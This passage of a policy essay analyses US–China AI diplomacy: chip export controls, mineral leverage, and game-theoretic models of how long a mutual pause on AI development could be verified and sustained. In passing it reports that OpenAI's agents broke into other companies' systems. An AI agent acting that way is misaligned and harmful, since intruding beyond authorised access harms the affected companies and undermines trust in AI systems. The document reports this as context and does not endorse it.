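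Chinese officials have usually responded to trade measures with their own. The day after the US government announced its limits on renting chips abroad, the foreign ministry called them economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The next day, Xi greeted Trump with a hug at Shenzhen airport.

In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, explained the warm welcome. She said Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions within the Trump administration and saw the president as their best hope of stopping more. If she is right, the restrictions gave the Chinese government a reason to keep talking.

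A less hopeful reading is that Xi's only aim was to keep talking. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thought Xi had achieved his goal of "dragging things out". If Kuo is right, the number of meetings is a poor measure of cooperation, and the many meetings of 2026 do little to answer the objection to separation.

### What might have happened without the controls

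Nobody can rerun these years without chip controls, and the dates fit several explanations.

The best evidence for the objection is the two-year halt in official AI safety engagement after Geneva, which Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke describes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). The Chinese delegation complained about restrictions at the Geneva meeting, so the restrictions may have helped to end the dialogue. But nuclear talks were suspended over Taiwan within two months, and an American election and a change of president followed. The nuclear statement in Lima also came during the halt, so the two governments could still agree on something about AI.

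Supporters of easier trade can also point to the easing of trade restrictions before the 2026 summits. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the Beijing meeting as part of six months of de-escalation, in which the US government eased controls on the H200 and on mid-range chips and equipment, while China suspended some of its mineral controls. Agreements on a dialogue and an incident channel followed. The easing may have helped, but over the same months, AI models became much better at hacking, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and both governments wanted to preserve a tariff truce. Any of these could have produced the talks.

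Observers disagree about why the US government took part in the talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by The Straits Times, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve them. If so, controls that protect the lead may help diplomacy. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times thought the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, which would mean that Chinese progress helps diplomacy.

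None of the agreements reached at these meetings required either government to stop training a model, admit an inspector or give up a weapon. They are evidence against the claim that restrictions prevent agreements requiring only minor concessions. They provide almost no evidence about whether restrictions prevent agreements requiring major ones, because neither government has proposed such an agreement.

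### When a restriction gives bargaining power

Supporters of keeping chip controls argue that China's leaders may prefer racing to a deal if China can buy all the chips it wants, but have more reason to accept limits on both countries if they expect to lose the race. They compare lifting the controls to giving up weapons, which a government offers to do as part of an arms treaty rather than beforehand in the hope that the other side follows.

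The controls give the US government no bargaining power if it will keep them whatever China does. Suppose that, leaving the controls aside, an agreement is worth *A* to the Chinese government and no agreement is worth *N*. Controls that stay in place either way reduce both values by *H*, so Chinese leaders compare *A* − *H* with *N* − *H*. The difference is still *A* − *N*, so the controls hurt China without making an agreement more attractive.

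Now suppose Chinese leaders see a probability *q* that the US government will lift the controls if they sign, and a probability *r* that it will lift them even if they don't. Signing is the better choice when

*A* + (*q* − *r*) × *H* > *N*

For example, if *q* is 30 percent and *r* is 20 percent, only a tenth of the cost of the controls counts in favour of signing. A restriction therefore gives bargaining power when it hurts the other side, the government that imposed it can lift it, and the other side believes that an agreement would bring relief and waiting would not.

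Chip controls could encourage China to agree to a pause on training larger models, even if nobody lifted them. Countries that stopped training larger models would need fewer chips, so a shortage would hurt China less under a pause than in a race. This incentive applies only to limits on training. It gives China no reason to share incident reports, and Chinese companies would still want chips to run their existing models.

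Export controls clearly hurt China. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, says they upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent after the November rule. But shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. A lasting restriction creates companies that profit from it, and they may not want their government to negotiate its removal.

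Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are also hurting China less over time, because smugglers get round them and developers such as DeepSeek get more from each chip through better algorithms and better use of memory. The essay is probably right that the effect is weakening, but it understates how much computing power still matters. The US has many times more of it for training, and better algorithms help American companies too.

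How much bargaining power the restrictions give also depends on the chip. Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's wish to build its own chips, The Straits Times reported. An offer to sell more H200s would therefore be worth little in a negotiation. Access to Nvidia's best chips, or to rented chips abroad, might be worth a great deal.

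Chinese leaders have little reason to think an AI agreement would ease US chip controls. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, told Chinese officials in 2023 that she would not negotiate over national security measures. No US administration has publicly offered to lift chip controls in return for limits on AI development. Trump has not asked for such limits either. The Straits Times reported that when he agreed to the incident channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

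Even a sincere US offer to lift chip controls might not last. Trump has two years left in office, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, said in The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter chip controls in the Congress that takes office in January. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider whether Congress could restore by law the controls the president had lifted.

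Waiting has also brought China relief from US export controls more than once. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and then allowed H200 sales, and neither step required China to do anything about AI safety. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that Trump has also acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the US refuses to supply them. That is a fair observation, but it gives Chinese leaders reason to think that waiting may bring more relief.

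Judged on these three points, the controls of late 2026 gave the US government little bargaining power over AI safety, even though they hurt China. The theory behind them is untested rather than disproven. To bargain with controls, a government would have to say what it wanted in exchange before China could make enough good chips of its own. Supporters can reply that a later administration might make that offer, so the controls should stay in place until then.

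### Whether "safety" has become a suspect word

Controls also affect trust, which the comparison above leaves out. A Chinese leader who sees them as an attempt to keep China weak will doubt that the US government would honour an agreement. In Jervis's reasoning, this lowers *p*, the probability of good faith. Critics of the controls argue that the US already has many ways to put pressure on China and that trust is scarcer, so adding pressure while reducing trust makes a deal less likely.

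Supporters of the controls answer that the diplomatic damage was already done after the controls began in 2022, and that removing them would not undo it. This is more convincing for old controls than for new ones, because each tightening seems to do further damage. Chinese ministries protested again when the US government tightened its chip rules in June 2026, three weeks after the Beijing summit (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). They protested more strongly in November, when the commerce ministry said that the new limits departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times. Withdrawing a hostile measure may not fully restore trust, but it should do more for trust than keeping the measure.

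US officials see the November rule as closing a loophole in an old restriction, while Chinese officials see it as a new restriction. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics warned, in a note quoted by NDTV Profit, that any understanding reached in Shenzhen could be harder to sustain if the Chinese government took the rule as new. In its first statements, the Chinese government did not indicate that it accepted the US description.

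Chinese leaders connect chip controls with AI safety in their speeches. Thorbecke reported that in July 2026 Xi said AI must stay under human control and, in the same remarks, opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The foreign ministry used almost the same phrase against the chip rule in November. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the US seemed to want both countries to manage AI's risks while it kept its technological advantage. Bessent describes the policy in similar terms. He told CNBC that the pledge on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs had to keep their lead.

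Despite such suspicion, the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for work with the US, in a commentary described in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026). Chinese officials appear to want both cooperation and access to technology, and to treat American offers of only one as a sign of bad faith.

Zilan Qian has argued that Americans make this worse by calling export controls "AI safety". According to a reply to her, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she reasons that some American researchers present their work on controls to Chinese colleagues expecting support, since everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe. The colleagues instead hear a plan to hold their country back. They then have less reason to trust those researchers on testing or incident reporting, and AI safety as a whole begins to look like a cover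 for containment.

The reply concedes most of these symptoms. It accepts that controls create winners and losers, and that people who agree that only a few actors should have dangerous AI will disagree about which ones. But it argues that controls still reduce risk by limiting how many actors can build such systems, and that different people can handle controls and engagement. The US government and the research organisation RAND work on controls, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, lead the engagement.

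That division of labour has worked to some extent. Thorbecke notes that Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial discussions since 2023, and that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. So the controls have not stopped people in China from studying or discussing AI safety. This doesn't show that Chinese officials would accept a safety proposal from the US government, because a government can't separate its controls from its diplomacy the way private groups can.

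The reply also compares chip controls to nuclear policy, in which governments restrict the spread of weapons while cooperating on reactor safety. The comparison holds only in part. Countries without nuclear weapons signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for promises that included access to peaceful nuclear technology, and China has made no such agreement on chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer match, because exporting countries founded it in the 1970s and set their rules without asking the buyers. But many governments applied those same rules, whereas the main chip controls are American and aimed largely at one rival.

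Qian's advice about language is sound whichever side is right about the controls. A researcher can think the controls reduce danger without expecting a Chinese colleague to welcome them. The reply also questions whether safety requires limits on Chinese frontier models, arguing that current models are well below the threshold for "dangerous". Mythos and the hacks by OpenAI's agents have made that argument much weaker.

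### China's critical minerals

China can bargain with its own restrictions on mineral exports. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use these materials in products such as semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

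In December 2024, after Biden expanded the chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US. It put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during the trade war over Trump's tariffs, and broadened its rare earth controls that October. Later that month, Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea. China then suspended several of the measures for a year, and the US suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

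The mineral controls met the conditions for bargaining power better than the chip controls have. They hurt American manufacturers quickly. The Chinese commerce ministry could suspend them with a notice, and no legislature was pressing it not to. American officials could also see what would get the controls eased. The Straits Times credits the controls with helping to make the US government back down in 2025.

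China's commerce ministry can still threaten to reimpose its December 2024 ban on critical mineral exports, because it has suspended the ban only for short periods. On November 24, 2026, it extended the suspension by just two months, to January 27. The wider trade truce runs out on January 10. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said that general license requirements remained, as did a separate ban on exports to the American military. The Chinese government could therefore take back, within weeks, most of what it has given up.

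NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which the US government holds off on new technology restrictions and China allows mineral exports. Both governments have reason to think the other has broken it. American officials complain that shipments of rare earth magnets fall short of what they expected, and Chinese officials complain about the November chip rule. The US government announced that rule eleven days before China's suspension of its minerals ban was due to end, so the threat of losing the minerals did not deter it. China extended the suspension regardless, which suggests that its leaders also had a lot to lose.

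This kind of leverage also weakens over time. Trump said in November that the US would have all the rare earths it needed within 10 months. That is optimistic, since mines and refineries usually take years to build, but American buyers are looking for other suppliers, and Chinese companies are looking for other chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong, quoted by NDTV Profit, said the Chinese government's priority was to end its reliance on the US within two or three years. Each government therefore has a reason to use its leverage soon, while the other still depends on its supplies.

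So far, the US and China have mostly used the bargaining power from their trade restrictions to get relief from each other's restrictions. The US government has held back on technology restrictions in exchange for Chinese minerals. Neither government has asked for a limit on AI development in return. If the US government ever wants to offer access to chips in exchange for such a limit, China may already expect part of that access in return for gallium and rare earths.

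## How the gap between the two countries affects an agreement to pause

How well a pause in AI development held would depend largely on how much time each country had to respond if the other secretly cheated. Export controls and trade can both change this response window, because they change how quickly the country that is behind could catch up.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026) models this problem with two countries, a leader that is ahead in AI and a follower. The model's main inputs come from estimates about the US and China.

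The model tests Plan A, a proposal from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from about 2030 to 2040. The two governments would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and put those in data centres that the other country could inspect.

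### How long a lead lasts after the leader stops

If a country with a six-month lead stops work, the follower may take much longer than six months to catch up. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, for example by using the leader's published methods or training models on the outputs of the leader's models. Gan calls this learning from the leader "diffusion". Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it each month, so diffusion slows and only the follower's own research continues at full speed.

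Suppose the capability gap is *G* when the leader stops. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. If *g* is the gap after *t* months, it shrinks at the rate

d*g*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*g*)

Starting from *G*, the solution is

*g* = (*G* + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower draws level when *g* reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time, the number of months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped advancing:

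*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

The quantity *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A high *u* means the follower gets most of its progress from the leader.

To compare this with the lead as people usually measure it, suppose the follower had been keeping pace before the halt. It was then moving at *a* + δ*G* a month, so its lag was *G* / (*a* + δ*G*) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

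*T* / lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. If the lag is six months and catching up takes 12, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies *u* / (1 + *u*), or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress.

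In this example, the follower closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months. The remaining 31 percent takes another six months because little is left to copy by then. A follower that had kept the same pace entirely through its own research would not slow down and would catch up in six months.

Gan's full model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research as it improves and that both countries' compute doubles every six months. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. When the full model is fitted to the same lag and 12-month catch-up time, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

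### How much Chinese progress depends on American work

Gan calculated the 80 percent figure from the AI Futures Project's two estimates rather than measuring it, and it changes a lot when those estimates change. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent.

Researchers can observe the lag. Epoch AI found, using its own capability index, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Putting seven months into Gan's formula gives a diffusion share of about 70 percent. The catch-up time is much harder to estimate because American developers have never paused.

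Some evidence suggests that China relies less on American work than the baseline assumes. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation does not fully explain the progress of Chinese labs. He pointed to methods in their published papers that American researchers recognise as real innovations.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that developers get their biggest gains from a stage of training in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. Outputs copied from another model mostly help to start this stage, so losing access to Western models would do little harm to this part of Chinese labs' work.

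Both arguments are about distillation, but diffusion also includes other ways of learning from the leader, such as a Chinese lab using a method from an American paper. So Chan and the essay give reasons to doubt a very high figure, but they don't give a better one.

Compute estimates offer a rough check on Gan's baseline, in which the follower does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed. By the square-root rule, that is how fast the leader would be with 1.7 percent of its actual compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China. That would put China at about 6 percent of the American level and its research at a quarter of the American speed, which is faster than the follower in Gan's baseline.

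Gan also ran a case in which the follower's own research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's. In that case, diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's progress, and the follower catches up in 9.1 months. If Chinese labs use their compute about as well as American ones, this case is probably closer to the truth than the 12-month baseline.

### What would make both countries keep a pause

A leader that pauses alone can use the time for safety research, but only until the follower catches up. In Gan's simulations, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces this to 29 percent, and a 12-month pause by both countries reduces it to 27 percent. The advantage of pausing together is that the pause can last longer. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3 percent.

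These results use the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of a 75 percent risk for a single country developing AI at full speed. They also assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it reaches that level too, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent, because the follower then rushes through the last stage of development with less safety research to draw on.

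Even when both countries would gain from a pause, each may gain more by cheating. Gan gives the four possible outcomes these values for each country:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats while the rival pauses (DC) | 3.2 |
| Both pause (CC) | 2.5 |
| Both race (DD) | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival cheats (CD) | 0.6 |

The values come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless only one is advancing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's value, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both countries pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

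This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each country will keep the pause only if it expects that cheating may fail. Suppose inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that they uncover it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Cheating is then no better than complying when

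*m* ≥ ln[(DC − DD) / (CC − DD)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

A shorter window requires more monitoring, which costs money. Gan assumes that each country pays 27 × *m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing (CC − DD), so *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056.

An agreement is possible only if the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. With these numbers, this is true when the response window is at least 6.9 months.

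At the start of the pause, the baseline follower's window is 12 months, so only 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter cheating. At that rate, inspectors would catch a cheater in time in just 32 percent of cases. This would deter a government that weighs gains and losses as Gan assumes, because being caught would leave it so much worse off. But it would not reassure a rival that wanted to be safe even if the other side cheated. By the same formula, cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

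For the pause to hold, the country that complies must also be willing to restart development if the other cheats. In the baseline it is willing, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. If racing looked dangerous enough, it might prefer to let the cheater go ahead, and the threat to restart would then not deter cheating.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

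Companies can keep building data centres during a pause in AI development, and under Plan A they do. The capability gap between the two countries stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute. Gan finds that the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year of full compliance and 5.7 months after two.

After 18.9 months, the catch-up time drops below the required 6.9 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from the pause. Officials who watched only the capability gap would see no change, so they could miss the point at which the agreement stopped being worth keeping.

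The agreement would end sooner if compute were built faster or if the leader were slower to respond to a breach. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. If the leader needed one month to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the agreement would last 14.8 months, and if it needed two, 10.9 months.

Gan's results suggest that Plan A's pause would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or an additional penalty for cheating to last its intended five years. Gan estimates that an agreement that also committed both countries to the same amount of safety research, with checks that they did it, would last 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

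Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the same concern about growing compute. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2040, progress that would once have taken a year might take a day.

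In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes that the US build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and that China build its own in Canada, where the US could do the same. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because destroying the rival's data centres would mean losing its own. Plan A also puts chip factories and robots at risk, so most of the physical economy could be destroyed too.

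Forethought leans towards instead banning new chip factories and data centres first, while letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model this would remove the cause of the shrinking window, because a secret programme begun in the third year would have no more compute than one begun in the first. But software is easier to steal or conceal than a data centre, and Forethought thinks systems that improve through more compute are probably safer.

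### Followers that do more of their own research

Gan also varied how the follower makes its progress. In each of the cases below, the follower starts six months behind:

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time after a year's pause (months) | How long the agreement lasts (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 12.0 | 8.6 | 18.9 |
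| 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | 3.3 | Never starts |
| None, with compute equal to the leader's | 4.4 | 2.4 | Never starts |

A follower that uses no diffusion can keep pace six months behind the leader if it has half the leader's compute. The leader had that much compute six months earlier, so the follower repeats the leader's progress six months later. When the leader stops, the follower continues at the same rate and catches up in six months. If it has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the baseline follower.

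If the two countries have equal capabilities, a secret programme would put the cheater ahead at once, so the time its rival has to respond depends on how large a lead would make a response impossible. If a six-month lead would be enough, no agreement can start at the assumed cost of monitoring. If it would take 12 months, an agreement lasts 12.4. Much therefore depends on how quickly a country could turn a lead in AI into military or political power, which nobody knows.

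Based on the compute estimate above, an agreement with China today would last closer to 8 months than 18.9. This inference is rough, but it shows how much the baseline depends on China getting most of its progress from American work.

### What this implies for separation and trade

Gan's model does not include trade policy directly, but one can infer from it that separation can lengthen or shorten the response window, depending on how the follower adapts.

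Suppose tighter security and limits on distillation cut the rate of diffusion in half. If the follower's own research does not change, its catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. If the follower makes up the whole loss through its own research, its catch-up time falls to 7.6 months, because it is no further behind than before but much better able to advance after the leader stops.

The policy can fail even if the follower makes up only part of the loss. In the simpler version of the model, with constant research speeds, halving diffusion no longer lengthens catch-up time once the follower's own research is about 60 percent faster. Under the square-root rule, that speedup would take about 2.6 times as much compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods.

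Chip controls make it harder for a follower to adapt in this way. Gan models hardware restrictions as a 25 percent cut in the speed of the follower's own research, which raises catch-up time to 13.5 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3 months. These increases are small, but limits on chips and diffusion reinforce each other, because a follower short of compute has more trouble replacing what it used to learn from the leader.

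Separation risks producing a self-sufficient rival after controls have worked for a few years. If China ends its reliance on American technology, it may still be six months behind, but a lead that short will give the US much less time to respond to cheating. An agreement would then be harder to reach than it is now.

An open market would not avoid this problem. If American companies sold China as many advanced chips as it wanted, China's compute could approach that of the US. In Gan's model, among followers that start six months behind, one with compute equal to the leader's catches up fastest, and no agreement begins when monitoring has its baseline cost. Unrestricted chip sales might improve relations in ways the model doesn't include, but they would not give either government more time to respond.

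Plan A has a similar weakness. Forethought reports that, before the deal, the US would have 80 percent of the world's compute and China 8 percent. By 2040, the US would have 35 percent and China 20 percent, and both would have access to the same published algorithms. The plan would therefore bring the two countries closer to being nearly equal, which is when Gan finds agreements hardest to sustain.

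But the promise of a more equal position may persuade China to sign. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A's supporters expect the Chinese government to welcome an enforced tie because China is currently losing the race. If the US used its lead to insist on terms that kept China behind, the Chinese government would have less reason to comply.

Gan's results support that concern. In the baseline, each country expects half of the strategic control if both race, and a pause preserves those shares. If the leader's expected share rises to 55 percent, the agreement lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9, and at 60 percent it lasts 2.9 months. The follower has less to gain from preserving a weaker position, so it is more tempted to break the agreement. Restrictions that widen the American lead could therefore give the US more time to respond while giving China more reason to cheat. Gan did not link these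 two effects, so the model can't show which is stronger.

A second model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), suggests the effect on the follower's motives could be large. It compares the value of winning a race to superintelligence safely with the harm from losing control of it. When the two countries are nearly level and neither fears losing control enough to hold back, both race because each is afraid the other will get there first. When one is far ahead, it may choose to pause, but the other may see a chance to overtake it.

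Roussel and colleagues' formulas show when the follower would join a pause in a contest where the winner gets everything and there is moderate uncertainty about who would win. If the countries are level, the follower will join once it thinks losing control would be about 0.8 times as bad as winning would be good. If it is very far behind, it will join only once it thinks losing control would be about 2.5 times as bad as winning would be good. The model leaves out inspections and the chance to restart after a breach, so it doesn't cover response windows. But it gives another reason not to assume that a bigger American lead always makes a pause easier.

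### What the model leaves out

Gan chose the values of the four outcomes for illustration, and the dates vary greatly with the assumed danger. When Gan replaced the game's milder risks of catastrophe with the simulated ones, the leader was at first unwilling to restart after a breach because racing was too dangerous. An agreement became possible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and it ended at 10.4 months. With a 25 percent risk at full speed instead of 75, the pause was worth so little to both countries that the agreement ended almost immediately.

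The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, which may be wrong. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, less than four months after it restarts. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

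The secret programme Gan describes is also large, because the follower resumes the research it was doing before the pause. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to limit a cheater to a much smaller project. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that a hidden Chinese project could start with 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the US clear evidence of a breach. According to Astral Codex Ten, a project of about that size would need more than a decade to set off a runaway burst of progress.

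Gan's 12 months and that decade conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different situations. Gan's follower is only six months behind and can use new chips as they arrive, while the hidden project has much further to go and can't easily add to its stock of chips. Which estimate is more useful depends on whether inspectors could find nearly all the chips.

The model leaves out any damage that restrictions such as chip controls do to trust. Each country values the outcomes the same way whether the other has spent years trying to limit its progress or has traded with it freely. Even without such damage, both countries racing remains a stable outcome after they sign an agreement to pause, because neither wants to be the only one that pauses.

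In the model, monitoring also costs only money. Real inspections can reveal military secrets or show an attacker where to strike. Gan acknowledges this omission and cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check an agreement can threaten a country's security. Including this security risk would make agreements harder to reach, whatever the size of the gap.

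The cost of monitoring affects the results as much as anything else in the model, and nobody has measured it. If it were twice what Gan assumes, even the baseline agreement could not start. If it were half, that agreement would last at least 31.8 months, and the required response window would fall from 6.9 months to 3.4.

Countries with equal compute could then agree to pause as well, because a follower six months behind would still need 4.4 months to catch up. By Gan's formula, the agreement would last only about five months, or about 11 if the follower had half the leader's compute and did all its own research. Cheaper monitoring would help whether the two industries separate further or trade more, but an agreement between near-equals would need it from the start.

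## What each side can see and check

Monitoring is easier when a government already knows a lot about its rival's AI industry. Much of what the US and Chinese governments know about each other comes from trade, publications and people who move between the two countries. Separation removes some, but not all, of that knowledge.

### What ordinary contact reveals

Shared suppliers are the best source of information about hardware. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, so a few companies know roughly how many exist and who bought them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole.

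These records cover fewer and fewer of the chips sold in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that Chinese suppliers were under pressure to meet up to 80 percent of demand. When Huawei sells a chip to a Chinese data centre, no American or Taiwanese company has a record of the sale.

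Cloud providers know how much computing power each customer rents and for how long, but the US government has not adopted ChinaTalk's proposal to make them identify their customers. The November 2026 limits on renting make such a requirement less useful, because a Chinese developer that moves from a Malaysian data centre to one run by Huawei is no longer covered by any American reporting rule.

Models are easier to observe, because foreign researchers can test a Chinese open-weight model the day it is released and may find signs of which chips its developer used. Chinese labs also publish many of their methods, and none of this access depends on trade in chips.

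Chinese officials see less of American models, because the best ones are closed and their developers block users in China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of US secrecy keeping the Chinese government from knowing that the US was building artificial general intelligence. Separation therefore seems to deprive the US government mostly of knowledge about chips, and the Chinese government mostly of knowledge about models.

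Researchers who change jobs or meet at conferences also spread news about what labs are working on. Most Chinese researchers already in the US have stayed, but travel warnings and limits on foreign staff reduce these contacts.

Free trade wouldn't keep all of these sources open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing itself will promote secrecy, so labs might stop publishing even if their governments allowed every chip sale.

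### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which rivals are often less safe when they know more about each other. Critics of separation usually assume that such knowledge makes rivals safer.

Each team in the model has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity.

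Suppose there are two teams, each of which thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), and μ is 2. The strongest possible team then has an advantage over the weakest worth twice what a team gains by dropping all precautions. The model gives these results:

| What each team knows | Safety the winner chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
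| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | The gap between the teams, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When teams know each other's capabilities as well, they take risks whenever they are close, so the winner is always a team that took risks. If μ rises to 4, the chance of disaster falls to 8 percent when each team knows only its own capability, but only to 23 percent when both teams know both capabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues found that open information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

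The model assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that certainty with a probability. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

*m* measures how decisive a small lead is. At zero, chance decides the winner, and at very high values even a small lead almost guarantees victory, as in the race Armstrong and colleagues described. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is high. Otherwise it is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile.

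In the main example, the balance changes when *m* is about 6. At that value, a state has a 65 percent chance of winning if its lead equals a tenth of what it would gain by dropping all precautions, and a 95 percent chance if its lead equals half that gain.

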